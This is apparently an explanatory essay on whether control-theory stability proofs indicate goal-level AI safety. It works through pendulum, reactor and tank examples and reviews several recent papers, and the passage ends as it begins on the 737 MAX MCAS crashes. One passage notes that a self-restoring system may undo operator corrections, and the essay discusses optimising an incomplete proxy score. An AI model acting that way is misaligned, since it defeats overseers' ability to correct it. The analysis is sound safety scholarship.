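# Is dynamical stability a meaningful proxy for goal-level AI safety?

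## What stability means in control theory and what it leaves open

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics concerned with how to measure a system, act on it, and prove in advance how it will behave. Its central results concern stability. Roughly, a system is stable if it settles down after a disturbance rather than moving further and further from its normal state. Engineers depend on stability proofs in aircraft, power grids, chemical plants and cruise control. Several researchers now want to apply such proofs to artificial intelligence, where most assurances of safety still come from testing. If someone proved an AI system stable, how much could we infer about whether it pursues the goals its designers intended?

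The question is difficult partly because its terms are ambiguous. "Stable" can refer to any of half a dozen properties, some much weaker than others, and "safe" means different things in control engineering and in debates about AI.

### State, feedback and set-point

A heated room with a thermostat has most of the parts of a control system. The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will behave. The room's state includes the radiator's temperature as well as the air's, because a hot radiator keeps warming the air after the boiler stops. *Feedback* means that a system's output influences its next input. The thermostat measures the air temperature, compares it with the number on the dial, and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. The number on the dial is the *set-point*, the value the controller is meant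 to reach and hold.

An *equilibrium* is a state that stays as it is when nothing disturbs it. If x stands for the state and ẋ = f(x) for its rate of change, an equilibrium x* satisfies f(x*) = 0. A good controller makes the equilibrium coincide with the set-point, but the two can differ. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a draughty room where the heater, at full power, can only hold 17. The temperature climbs to 17 and stays there, and it returns to 17 after someone opens a window and shuts it again. The room therefore has a stable equilibrium three degrees below the set-point.

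Stability also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was unstable by itself and stayed in the air because the pilot corrected it continuously. Feedback can also destabilise a system. For example, a thermostat with a slow heater and a slow sensor can make the temperature overshoot in both directions. So anyone who claims that an AI system is stable needs to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model together with its users, its monitors and the data it will later be trained on.

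### How a pendulum comes to rest

Take a weight on a rigid rod, free to swing in a full circle, with some friction at the pivot. Its state is a pair of numbers: the angle θ, measured from the hanging position, and the angular speed w. In units that set the mass, the rod's length and gravity to one, the equations of motion are

θ̇ = w,  ẇ = −sin θ − c·w,

where c > 0 is the friction. There are two equilibria, both with w = 0: hanging straight down (θ = 0) and balancing straight up (θ = π).

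The basic notion of stability goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025), in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, give the standard definition. An equilibrium x* is *stable in Lyapunov's sense* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

|x(0) − x*| ≤ δ implies |x(t) − x*| ≤ ε for all t ≥ 0.

An equilibrium is stable if, for any tolerance, however tight, a system that starts close enough to it stays within that tolerance forever. A hanging pendulum meets this definition, but an upright one doesn't, because any nudge tips it over.

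Checking the definition directly would mean solving the equations from every starting point. Lyapunov's method, which he published in his dissertation of 1892, avoids that. A *Lyapunov function* V is an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory:

V(x*) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for x ≠ x*,  V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ 0.

If such a function exists, the equilibrium is stable, and verifying the inequality takes only the equations of motion. For the pendulum the obvious candidate is its energy, kinetic plus potential:

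V = w²/2 + 1 − cos θ.

Differentiating gives V̇ = w·ẇ + sin θ·θ̇ = w(−sin θ − c·w) + w·sin θ = −c·w². The two gravity terms cancel, leaving only the friction term. Energy therefore never increases, so a pendulum that starts near the bottom with little speed stays near the bottom.

That much would also hold with no friction at all, when V stays constant and the weight swings for ever at the same small amplitude. To show that the pendulum stops, one needs *asymptotic stability*: the equilibrium is stable, and in addition there is a δ > 0 such that

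|x(0) − x*| ≤ δ implies x(t) → x* as t → ∞.

The university lecture *Lecture 03 Stability* defines asymptotic stability as stability plus attraction, and both conditions are needed. A point that moves round a circle according to θ̇ = 1 − cos θ always ends up at θ = 0, but if it starts slightly past zero, it travels the whole way round first. So θ = 0 is attracting but not stable. A guarantee about where a system ends up can still allow a long excursion on the way.

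The argument for the pendulum needs one more result, because V̇ = −c·w² is zero at the top of every swing, where the weight pauses. In the tutorial *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (2007), the control theorist Jan Willems recalls that, under mild conditions, bounded trajectories approach the largest set of states within {V̇ = 0} that the motion never leaves. A pendulum that pauses at an angle immediately starts to fall, so it can remain in {V̇ = 0} only at the two equilibria. If it starts with energy below 2, the energy of the upright position, it cannot reach that position, so it comes to rest hanging down.

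This derivation holds whether or not anyone wants the pendulum to hang down. For the load on a crane, hanging still is the desired result. For a self-balancing scooter, which is a pendulum standing on its pivot, reaching the hanging position means crashing. For a grandfather clock, coming to rest is a failure that the mechanism exists to prevent. The friction term, the energy function and the proof are the same in all three cases.

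The fact that the motion always lowers V does not show what the system is "for". Willems gives an example using a looser definition of a Lyapunov function, one that does not require a minimum. The temperature in a perfectly insulated vessel never changes, so every function of temperature is non-increasing and counts as a Lyapunov function, as does its negative. Even under the stricter definition, an analyst picks V because it makes the proof work. Ames and colleagues also cite the converse theorem that every stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function, which would mean that unwanted stable equilibria have them too.

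### Systems that the outside world pushes

An isolated pendulum is a poor model of anything that interacts with people. Once a system has inputs u and outputs y, the first thing to ask is whether modest inputs can produce enormous outputs. A system has *bounded-input bounded-output stability* if for every limit M on the input there is a finite limit N on the output:

|u(t)| ≤ M for all t implies |y(t)| ≤ N for all t.

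By convention the system starts at rest. *Boundedness* in general means that a state or output never exceeds some finite limit.

Adding a motor to the pendulum gives ẇ = −sin θ − c·w + u, where u is the motor's torque. If u never exceeds M, friction keeps the speed below (M + 1)/c, so the system is stable in this sense when the output is speed. The same system is not stable when the output is the total angle turned, counting every revolution, because a steady torque of 2 overcomes gravity and keeps the pendulum spinning, so the angle grows without limit. A proof of boundedness therefore covers only the variables chosen as outputs, and someone has to choose them. The bound may also be too loose to be useful. With c = 0.1 and a torque of at most 1, for example, it only guarantees that the speed stays below 20.

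*Input-to-state stability* is stricter. It covers the whole state and separates the fading influence of the starting point from the continuing influence of disturbances. With the equilibrium at zero, it requires functions β and γ such that for every starting state and every bounded input

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |u|).

Here β shrinks to zero as time passes, and γ is zero for zero input and grows with the size of the input. A simple room model satisfies this condition. Let z be the distance of the temperature from its resting value and d a draught of strength at most D, with ż = −k·z + d and k > 0. Then |z(t)| ≤ |z(0)|·exp(−k·t) + D/k. The effect of the starting temperature fades over time, and halving D halves the bound on the deviation that remains. The motor-driven pendulum does not satisfy the condition, because a torque of 2 makes its angle grow without bound.

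A system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a suitable kind of Lyapunov function, which provides an energy-like test for the property (*Data-driven input-to-state stabilization*, 2024). *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) applies the definition to gradient flows in machine learning, where parameters move continuously downhill on a loss function while errors disturb the descent. Input-to-state stability there guarantees that the parameters stay near the minimum of the loss despite the errors, but not that the loss was a good one to minimize.

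*Dissipativity* extends Lyapunov's idea to systems that exchange something with their surroundings. Willems introduced it in 1972. It needs a *supply rate* s(u, y), the rate at which energy or some other quantity flows in from outside, and a *storage function* V(x) ≥ 0, the amount held inside. The system is dissipative with respect to s if, for all times t₁ ≤ t₂,

V(x(t₂)) − V(x(t₁)) ≤ ∫ s(u(t), y(t)) dt, integrated from t₁ to t₂.

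The stored energy V never rises by more than the energy supplied. When the system is closed and the supply is zero, this inequality reduces to Lyapunov's condition that V never increases.

The lecture slides *Dissipative Systems* require only that the storage function be real-valued, while van der Schaft (2017), in *L2-Gain and Passivity Techniques in Nonlinear Control*, and Willems's tutorial require it to be non-negative. A non-negative storage function limits the energy that can be drawn from the system to what it held at the start plus whatever was supplied. Without a lower bound, the dissipation inequality would allow a system to deliver energy forever.

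The motorised pendulum satisfies the inequality with its energy as storage, since V̇ = u·w − c·w² ≤ u·w, and u·w is the mechanical power of the motor. The pendulum contains no hidden source of energy, but the inequality doesn't limit how much energy the motor supplies, so a dissipative pendulum can still swing hard enough to break a window. Dissipativity also doesn't determine a unique storage function, which is another reason not to mistake the function for a goal. Willems shows that the possible functions range from the energy that can be extracted from a given state to the energy needed to bring the system there.

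### The other meaning of "dissipative"

Some authors use the same word for something else. Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, call a system dissipative if there is a bounded set M which trajectories never leave once inside, and which every trajectory approaches:

dist(x(t), M) → 0 as t → ∞.

Neural networks can be trained to forecast chaotic systems such as turbulent fluids. When a network repeatedly takes its own predictions as input, small errors can build up until the forecast diverges to infinity. One remedy is an extra layer that corrects each prediction so that a learned energy function shrinks by a fixed factor whenever the state lies outside a certain region. This provably keeps the forecasts finite, however many steps the network runs.

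The two definitions are not equivalent. Willems's heated vessel warms at exactly the rate at which heat flows in, so it satisfies the dissipation inequality with equality. But no bounded region captures all its trajectories, because its temperature rises without limit under continued heating and stays constant when the vessel is isolated. Goertzen and colleagues' definition, by contrast, contains no supply rate, so it does not account for what flows in or out. The pendulum with friction satisfies both definitions when its motor is off and its angle is read as a position on a circle.

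The second sense guarantees only that trajectories don't leave the bounded region. Inside that region, in the systems that Goertzen and colleagues study, two trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially fast, and nobody can predict either one far ahead. Below, "dissipativity" means Willems's inequality unless noted otherwise.

### Staying inside a permitted set

Often the engineer cares less about where a system settles than about where it must never go. A set C of states has *forward invariance* if a trajectory that starts inside C never leaves it: x(0) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0. The usual tool for proving it is a *barrier function* h, which is non-negative exactly on the permitted set and obeys

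ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall. The closer the state comes to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

Suppose a wall stands beside the pendulum at 30 degrees, and let h = 0.12 − V. Then ḣ = c·w² ≥ 0, so the condition holds, and a pendulum that starts near the bottom with energy below 0.12 never swings past about 28 degrees. If the pendulum has a motor, an engineer can use the same inequality as a filter that changes the commanded torque only when it would break the condition. Roboticists routinely use such filters, and some researchers have tried them on the text that language models produce.

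Control engineers call this property "safety", and Ames and colleagues use the word the same way, with "forward set invariance" in brackets after it. The property is narrower than the word suggests. A pendulum bolted in place would never hit a wall, but it would never do anything useful either. And the proof rules out a collision with the wall only because somebody knew about the wall and included it in h.

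The requirements above (that a system converge, stay bounded, be dissipative or remain in a permitted set) are all *stability constraints* in the broad sense. A *certificate* is a function or proof that shows that a stated model satisfies such a constraint. If the real system differs from the model, the certificate may not apply.

### Goal-level safety

None of these definitions refers to a system's purpose. A system has *goal-level safety* if it steers towards what its designers and the people it affects intended. The definition needs to include the people affected because a system can work exactly as its owner intended and still fail them, as when a landlord locks a thermostat at 14 degrees and the tenants are cold.

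Convergence, avoidance of forbidden states and pursuit of the intended goal are thus separate properties, and a system can have any one without the others. The fallen scooter has converged. A delivery robot that avoids every pedestrian but drives to the wrong address has avoided the forbidden states without achieving its goal. A working clock does what its owner wants but never converges to an equilibrium. Its pendulum follows a *limit cycle*, an isolated closed path that a system repeats. The cycle is stable if nearby trajectories return to it, as the pendulum's motion does after a light tap.

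*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, also separates these notions. For a system A, it defines safety as not leaving the set of states that A desires, stability as the tendency to return to that set after a disturbance, and robustness as staying in it despite disturbances. It defines alignment differently, as a relation among several systems in which each gains at least as much from working together as it would if some of them acted selfishly.

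Brcic and Yampolskiy define stability in terms of what A desires, whereas Lyapunov's definition uses only distances. To conclude that an asymptotically stable pendulum is also stable in the survey's sense, someone must add the premise that its equilibrium lies in the desired set, and the question of goals is whether that premise holds. A stable AI system returns to what A wants, and A could be a person or the AI system itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that even perfect control by a human would fall short of safety, because people make unsafe choices, and that human values differ between the short and the long term. They deliberately keep their definitions informal and offer no theorem that separates stability from alignment, but the pendulum example is enough to show that the two differ.

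### Who proposes stability as a route to AI safety

Claims about stability in the AI safety literature differ considerably in strength. Some researchers build particular feedback controllers, including ones for AI systems that keep changing themselves. Three recent papers make more general arguments.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, treat stability as one engineering property among several. They define AI safety as ensuring that systems "function as intended" throughout their lives while preventing harm, and they propose three measurable properties to support it. Robustness means that specified nuisances, such as sensor noise, leave a system's behaviour unchanged. Sensitivity means that the behaviour does change, by a specified amount, when something relevant changes, such as the movement of a child on the pavement.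 Stability applies to systems with an internal memory. Let P_t be the system's input-output behaviour at step t, written as a probability distribution over outputs for given inputs, and let D_t be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P_t from P_{t−1}, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are equal. The system is stable if, except at moments when circumstances change,

D_{t+1} − D_t ≤ 0.

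This condition follows Lyapunov's, with D in place of V, but the analogy is loose. A Lyapunov function for an intended behaviour would measure the distance from that behaviour, whereas D measures how much the behaviour changed in the last step. A system that gives the same wrong answer every time therefore has a D of zero. The condition does not even exclude *drift*, the gradual movement of a system's behaviour or internal state away from a reference. Suppose the outputs follow a bell curve of variance one whose centre moves by 0.1 in the same direction at every step. D stays at 0.005, so the condition holds, but after a thousand steps the centre has moved by 100.

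The scope of Ullrich and colleagues' paper is also narrower than its title might suggest. They class transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as having no internal memory, so the stability property does not apply to a transformer taken alone. Their examples come from automated driving: a tracker that should settle after a car enters the scene, and a motion predictor that should settle after something blocks its view. They leave implementation and evaluation to future work. They also say that a detailed specification of the intended function "seems mandatory"; in their scheme, this specification comes first, and stability is one of the things to check against it.

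*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper, argues more broadly that alignment research lacks a formal foundation and that control theory can supply one. It says researchers should organise their methods into a ten-layer "Alignment Control Stack" running from hardware up to social institutions. Stability analysis is only one of the tools Perrier proposes, along with estimation, robust control and game theory, and he wants them to supplement existing alignment methods.

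In Perrier's worked example, one controller adjusts a model's weights during training and a second makes small corrections to the model's output. Together they keep a score y close to a target y*, for instance a toxicity score below some threshold. Perrier describes the target as "policy-defined", so the goal comes from outside the mathematics. The example's cost function penalises the distance of the weights w from a desired value w*, but the feedback law as printed, u = −K·w, pulls the weights towards zero. It brings them to w* only if w is read as the deviation from w*. The loop is stable on either reading, so checking its stability would not have caught the difference.

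Perrier considers the objection from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system can satisfy the letter of any formal objective without doing what its designers intended. Perrier replies that this problem affects every method based on optimisation, and that control theory has tools for worst cases and adversaries. The problem is indeed that general, but this concedes that control theory has it too. The tools help when the designer can describe the range of possible errors in advance. However, a controller that is robust to a 10 per cent error in its measurements still steers by those measurements, so if the score leaves out something people care about, robust control will keep the system on target for the incomplete score.

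The strongest wording comes from a physics paper, Fagan's *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), which defines intelligence as the ratio of the work a system brings about in its surroundings to the information it irreversibly processes. From this definition, Fagan derives conditions for intelligence to last. The rates of work and irreversible processing must stay within limits, and the system must recover its internal structure after a disturbance without exhausting its resources. Fagan writes that systems that violate these conditions cannot remain stable, beneficial or predictable, "regardless of their specified objectives".

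If the stability conditions hold for every objective, meeting them cannot show whether a system's objective is good or bad. Fagan comes close to saying this. In Fagan's account, a system that fails to preserve its structure limits itself because its errors accumulate, and the harder safety problem is a highly intelligent system that preserves and repairs itself indefinitely. For that problem, Fagan looks beyond stability to "symbiotic coupling", in which humans and machines each support the other's functioning. One could add that an operator's attempt to correct a system is also a disturbance to it, so a system that reliably returns to its previous internal state after disturbances may do the same after corrections.

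### Necessary, evidence, or enough

When someone offers stability as a proxy for goal-level safety, the offer can mean three things.

"Stability is enough" means that every stable system pursues the intended goal. A single stable system with the wrong goal, such as the fallen scooter, refutes this. People rarely defend the claim in this bare form. They tend to mean stability around an already well-chosen target, which is much more reasonable. If 20 degrees is the right temperature, a thermostat that provably holds 20 degrees is what one wants. But a user can change the set-point without affecting the loop's stability, so the choice of target needs its own justification.

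"Stability is necessary" means that no system has goal-level safety without it. The clock is a counterexample if stability means convergence to an equilibrium, but not if it means boundedness. It is hard to think of a machine that serves its users well while its temperature or speed grows without limit. Fagan's conditions belong under this reading. If a necessity claim is true, engineers have a reason to reject unstable systems, but not yet a reason to trust stable ones.

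"Stability is evidence" is the most modest reading and the hardest to judge, because one counterexample does not settle it. It is a claim about frequencies. By Bayes' rule, learning that a system is stable multiplies the odds that its goal is the intended one by

P(stable | intended goal) / P(stable | unintended goal).

If systems with good and bad goals pass the test equally often, the ratio is one and passing is no evidence about the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of systems with the intended goal are stable and 80 per cent of the others are. Passing then multiplies the odds that a system has the intended goal by about 1.2, while failing cuts those odds to a quarter of what they were. In that case, failing a stability test could be a useful warning, but passing would be only weak evidence of the intended goal. The real rates will differ by type of stability and type of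 system, and estimating them requires cases in which someone has examined both the goal and the stability.

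## One stable regulator, many possible goals

A chemical reactor whose contents release heat as they react makes a good test case, because it runs away if nobody controls it. Let x be its temperature, in degrees above the point at which the heat of reaction and the natural losses balance. The warmer the mixture, the faster it heats itself. An operator can also add heat at a rate u, or remove it when u is negative. In suitable units,

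ẋ = x + u.

Suppose the operator wants to hold the temperature at a target r and uses the control law

u = −r − 3(x − r).

The term −r removes heat as fast as the reactor produces it at the target. The other term corrects deviations, and its coefficient of 3 is the *gain*. Substituting gives ẋ = x − r − 3(x − r) = −2(x − r). With e = x − r for the error, and r constant,

ė = −2e,  V = e²/2,  V̇ = e·ė = −2e².

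V is zero at the target and falls everywhere else, so the target is asymptotically stable from any starting temperature.

Suppose the chemist intended a target of 20 but somebody typed 35. The control law becomes u = 70 − 3x instead of u = 40 − 3x. Under either law, a reactor that starts ten degrees from its target is 1.4 degrees away after one unit of time and 0.2 degrees away after two. The stability proof is also the same, because r does not appear in the equation for the error. Every target passes the stability test, so the likelihood ratio from the previous section is exactly one, and passing is no evidence about whether the chemist intended 20 or 35.

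A more realistic model can separate the two targets, but not by which one the chemist intended. Suppose the cooling system can remove heat at a rate of at most 30. Holding the reactor at 20 takes a cooling rate of 20, which is available, and the loop still works from any starting temperature between −30 and 30. Holding it at 35 would take a rate of 35, so the temperature runs away. A stability analysis would now catch the typing error. But if the chemist had wanted 35 and somebody had typed 20, the mistaken target would pass the same analysis and the intended one would fail, because 35 needs more cooling than the system can provide.

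### Kalman's inverse problem

The controller itself may contain more information than the fact that it is stable. In optimal control, a designer chooses an objective function, such as a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort, and computes the controller that minimises it. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the reverse problem of finding the objective functions for which a given stabilising controller is optimal. If there were only one, an observer could work back from the controller to its purpose.

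For the reactor the answer takes a few lines. Let v = u + r be the heating beyond what holds the target, so that ė = e + v, and let the controller be v = −k·e. Any gain k above 1 stabilises the loop. Take the cost

J = ∫ (q·e² + ρ·v²) dt, integrated from the start to infinity,

where q is the price of error and ρ > 0 the price of effort. If q = ρ·k(k − 2), then

q·e² + ρ·v² = ρ(v + k·e)² − d/dt(ρ·k·e²),

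as one can check by multiplying out. For any control that brings the error to zero, integrating gives

J = ρ·k·e(0)² + ρ ∫ (v + k·e)² dt.

The first term depends only on the starting error. The integral is never negative, and it is zero when v = −k·e. So a gain of k is optimal when q/ρ = k(k − 2), and any other ratio has a different optimal gain. The reactor's gain of 3 is optimal for someone who weights squared error three times as heavily as squared effort.

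For gains between 1 and 2, the formula gives a negative q, which would mean that the designer prefers larger errors. These gains stabilise the reactor, but they are not optimal for any sensible cost of this form. Starting from an error of one degree, a gain of 1.5 accumulates a total squared error of 1 and a total squared effort of 2.25. A gain of 3 uses the same total effort and accumulates a quarter of the error, so nobody who wants to reduce error would choose 1.5.

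Being optimal for some sensible cost function is therefore a stricter condition than being stable, and it adds robustness. Krstić and Tsiotras (1999), in *Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a Rigid Spacecraft*, trace the inverse approach to Kalman's work on how much error an optimal loop can tolerate in its controller's strength and timing. With a gain of 3, the reactor stays stable as long as the heating and cooling equipment delivers more than a third of what the controller commands, but with a gain of 1.5 the equipment must deliver more than two thirds.

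This margin keeps the reactor stable but doesn't ensure that it settles at the target. Suppose the target is 20 and the equipment delivers half of what the controller commands. Then ẋ = x + (40 − 3x)/2 = 20 − x/2, and the reactor is still stable but settles at 40. Because engineers know where the reactor is supposed to settle, they usually correct such an offset by adding a term that accumulates the error over time and keeps adjusting the command until the error is gone.

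### Costs that agree until something changes

Even when a sensible cost function exists, it is not unique. The simplest ambiguity is scale. In *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) study how to reconstruct cost functions from an optimal controller that acts over a finite period. Multiplying every weight in the cost function by the same positive number leaves the controller unchanged, so they note that the problem has no unique answer without further information. Most earlier studies remove this ambiguity by fixing the weight on effort at one. The ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every weight does not change the preferences that the cost function represents.

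Other ambiguities do matter. The reactor controller u = 40 − 3x comes to rest at 20, and it would be natural to infer that its designer wanted 20. That designer might have minimised 3(x − 20)² + (u + 20)², which prices only the effort beyond what holds 20 degrees. But consider a designer who would like the reactor at 26.7 degrees (80/3, to be exact) and pays for all the cooling, with the cost 3(x − 80/3)² + u². This cost satisfies

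3(x − 80/3)² + u² = (u + 3x − 40)² − d/dt(3x² − 80x) + 1600/3.

Over a long run at bounded temperatures, the derivative averages to zero and the constant is the same for every controller. So u = 40 − 3x also minimises the long-run average of this cost, and the two designers would build the same controller. If the penalty on effort fell to a fifth in both costs and they redesigned their controllers, the first reactor would still rest at 20, but the second would rest at 25.

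With more than one state variable, a cost can change in ways that leave no trace in the behaviour at all. Consider a tank in which y is the water level above a desired mark, w is the net inflow, and u is the rate at which a valve changes that inflow:

ẏ = w,  ẇ = u.

Engineers call this system a double integrator. The controller u = −y − 2w, with gains [1, 2], brings the level to the mark without oscillating. Now look for costs of the form

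J = ∫ (q₁₁·y² + 2q₁₂·y·w + q₂₂·w² + u²) dt

for which this controller is optimal. Kalman's conditions fix q₁₁ = 1 and q₂₂ = 2. They leave the cross term q₁₂ free. The only restriction on it is that the cost should never reward a deviation, which requires |q₁₂| ≤ √2.

The cross term is free because it is a *total derivative*. Since ẏ = w, the quantity 2q₁₂·y·w is the rate of change of q₁₂·y². Over any run that ends at the mark it adds up to −q₁₂·y(0)², whatever happens on the way. With q₁₂ = −1, a tank that starts one unit too full incurs an extra cost of 1 under every controller that empties it to the mark, so the term cannot favour one controller over another. (Designers of reward functions for learning programs add terms of this kind deliberately, to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.)

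The cancellation depends on the plant. Suppose the tank acquires an outlet that drains faster the higher the level, so that ẏ = w − y, where w now counts only the inflow that the valve governs. The product y·w is then no longer a total derivative. Solving the optimal control problem again gives

u = −0.50·y − 1.73·w for q₁₂ = 1,
u = +0.24·y − 1.24·w for q₁₂ = −1.

When the level is too high and the inflow is at its resting value, the controller for q₁₂ = 1 starts to close the valve, whereas the controller for q₁₂ = −1 starts to open it. Both loops are stable. With q₁₂ = −1, a high inflow reduces the cost while the level is high, and the controller can open the valve to get this reduction now that the outlet lowers the level unaided. On the original tank, no amount of observation could have shown which of the two costs the designer had used.

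Extra knowledge can narrow the set of possible goals. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who already knows the penalties on all deviations can recover the penalties on effort uniquely if and only if the rows of the controller's gain matrix are linearly independent over the period. This condition fails when two actuators have the same effect on the plant. But the theorem assumes the observer knows the deviation penalties, which are most of what a safety analyst would be trying to find out.

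### Every stable system descends something

As the pendulum example illustrated, we cannot tell what a system is for from a falling Lyapunov function. This point holds generally because, by the *converse Lyapunov theorems*, stability implies that such a function exists.

Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, surveys these results. José Luis Massera gave the first for asymptotic stability in 1949. His construction follows the system from a given state, applies a suitable increasing function α to its distance from the equilibrium at each moment, and adds up the results:

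V(x) = ∫ α(distance from equilibrium at time τ) dτ, from now to infinity.

For the reactor with α(s) = s², the distance shrinks as |e|·exp(−2τ), and the integral is e²/4. This is half the function used above and serves equally well. In 1955 Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil, who submitted their papers eight weeks apart, proved that if the equations of motion are continuous, every uniformly globally asymptotically stable equilibrium has an infinitely differentiable Lyapunov function. ("Uniformly" means that the guarantee doesn't depend on the starting time, and "globally" that it holds from every state.)

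Kellett notes that for equilibria that are merely stable, the function may have to depend on time even when the system's equations do not. Ames and colleagues' brief statement of the result leaves out this qualification.

Massera's recipe builds a Lyapunov function by measuring distances from wherever the system comes to rest. For the mistyped reactor, it yields a valid function with its minimum at 35. Even with the equilibrium fixed, a stable linear system has a different Lyapunov function for every way of weighting the deviations. If ẋ = Ax is asymptotically stable, then for every positive definite matrix Q there is a positive definite P with AᵀP + PA = −Q, and xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function. An analyst who reports that the system "minimises" one of these functions has chosen it from infinitely many.

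These theorems guarantee that a Lyapunov function exists, but that doesn't mean anyone can write it down. Kellett compares them with Claude Shannon's theorem, which proved that good error-correcting codes exist without supplying them. Finding an explicit Lyapunov function for a complicated machine is therefore difficult and useful. An engineer who finds one learns that the machine is stable, and often from how wide a range of states.

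*Inverse optimality* extends the argument from Lyapunov functions to costs. A *control Lyapunov function* is defined for a plant before its controller is chosen. At every state except the target, it is positive and at least one available control action makes it decrease. In 1996 Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović showed that, under stated conditions, every such function is the *value function* of some meaningful cost, which means it gives the least total cost still to come from each state. Their theorem also covers disturbances, which they treat as moves by an opponent in a game.

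Krstić and Tsiotras use a version that is easy to try on the reactor. Take a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u and a stabilising controller of the form

u = −R(x)⁻¹·(∂V/∂x · g(x))ᵀ,

where R(x) is a positive weight on effort. Multiply the controller by any number β ≥ 2. The stronger controller is optimal for a cost ∫ (l(x) + uᵀRu) dt, and a formula gives l(x), the penalty on the state, once the controller is known. For the reactor, start with V = e²/2 and the gain of 1.5 that no sensible cost could justify. It corresponds to R = 2/3. Doubling it gives a gain of 3, and the formula returns the cost 2e² + (2/3)v². Its ratio of prices is 3, as Kalman's condition requires, and its value function is 4V.

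In this procedure, the engineer finds a controller that stabilises the plant, strengthens that controller, and then computes the cost function it minimises. Krstić and Tsiotras call this cost function "meaningful" only in the sense that it puts a positive penalty on every deviation of the state and every use of control. They also point out that it depends on the plant's dynamics and that the method restricts which cost functions a designer can have. Designing a controller directly from a cost function requires solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation that is often too hard to solve. The inverse method appeals to engineers because it avoids this step and delivers similar robustness.

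The reactor at 35 degrees also optimises a meaningful cost, so a proof that a system does this shows only that the system decreases some function. A falling Lyapunov function shows the same thing.

### Writing the intended target into the certificate

A control engineer can fairly object that a careful designer chooses V first, rather than finishing the controller and then looking for any function that happens to fall. The designer places V's minimum at the intended target and then requires the controller to make V fall, so the goal is part of the certificate.

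For the reactor this works. Fix V = (x − 20)²/2 and test the mistyped controller, under which ẋ = −2(x − 35). Then

V̇ = −2(x − 20)(x − 35),

which at 30 degrees is +100. The controller fails the test, and no cleverer choice of function could save it, because it heats a reactor that is already at exactly 20. None of the non-uniqueness results above weakens this test, since nobody is trying to infer the goal from the behaviour.

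Krstić and Tsiotras study a real engineering task of this kind, bringing a spacecraft to rest pointing in a given direction. The spacecraft's state consists of three numbers for orientation and three for angular velocity, so the goal is a single point in a six-dimensional space. They build V around this point and prove that the craft reaches it. In simulation, a craft that starts almost upside down, 2.5 radians from its target, turns round and stops. Varying one design parameter changes the torques a great deal but the motion hardly at all, so someone who watched only the orientation would have trouble telling which cost function the controller minimises. This doesn't matter much to the spacecraft's owner, because the craft ends up pointing in the direction they wanted.

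However, this approach requires someone to fix the target independently of the controller. If an analyst, or a program that searches for Lyapunov functions, may place the minimum wherever the system comes to rest, the test can no longer detect a wrong target. The model also has to be right. With equipment at half strength, V = (x − 20)²/2 falls in the model while the actual reactor climbs to 40. Krstić and Tsiotras mention a similar weakness in their optimal controller, which depends on the craft's moments of inertia. Engineers may not know these accurately.

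The designer must also be able to express the target in terms of the state. The target can be a set of states as well as a single point. If any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees is acceptable, V can measure the distance to that range, and the theorems Kellett surveys include converse results for closed sets, including unbounded ones. Unbounded sets are needed to describe a reactor that follows a dial. Treat the setting r as a second state variable that stays constant unless the operator changes it. The target "the temperature equals whatever the dial reads" is then the line x = r, and V = (x − r)²/2 certifies convergence to it. This is the same proof that worked equally well for 20 and 35 degrees. It fully certifies that the reactor follows the dial, which is a large part of what people want from many machines.

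In general, a goal can be represented as a region of state space when the current values of the state variables determine whether it has been met. Adding variables often makes this possible for goals that depend on history. For example, a rule that a batch may spend no more than ten minutes above 25 degrees can't be checked from the current temperature alone, but it can be checked from the state if we add a clock that runs only when the temperature is above 25.

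The method fails when nobody knows how to compute the missing variable. For example, a school that wants its pupils to understand algebra might track their exam marks. A class that learned algebra and a class that saw the exam paper in advance can have identical marks, so no region in the space of marks separates them. The state would have to include the pupils' understanding, which the school uses the exam to estimate because it can't measure it directly. A designer can still prove that the marks converge to 90 per cent, but to conclude that the pupils understand algebra, they also need evidence that high marks indicate understanding in this school, with its particular incentives.

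## Aircraft controllers that acted on a false sensor reading

When an aircraft sensor breaks, its reading can stop tracking the quantity it measures even though nobody has adapted to the measure, as pupils and teachers adapt to an exam. The flight recorder then shows, second by second, how a controller responded to the false reading. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after such a fault, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a control program called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because one sensor's reading was far too high.

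### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737 model, mounted higher and farther forward. In *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that the pilot's control column would be easier to pull than regulations allow without "the added stability from the STS and MCAS function". This would happen in a few unusual conditions, such as tight turns and the approach to a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. STS is the Speed Trim System, an older program that now includes MCAS.

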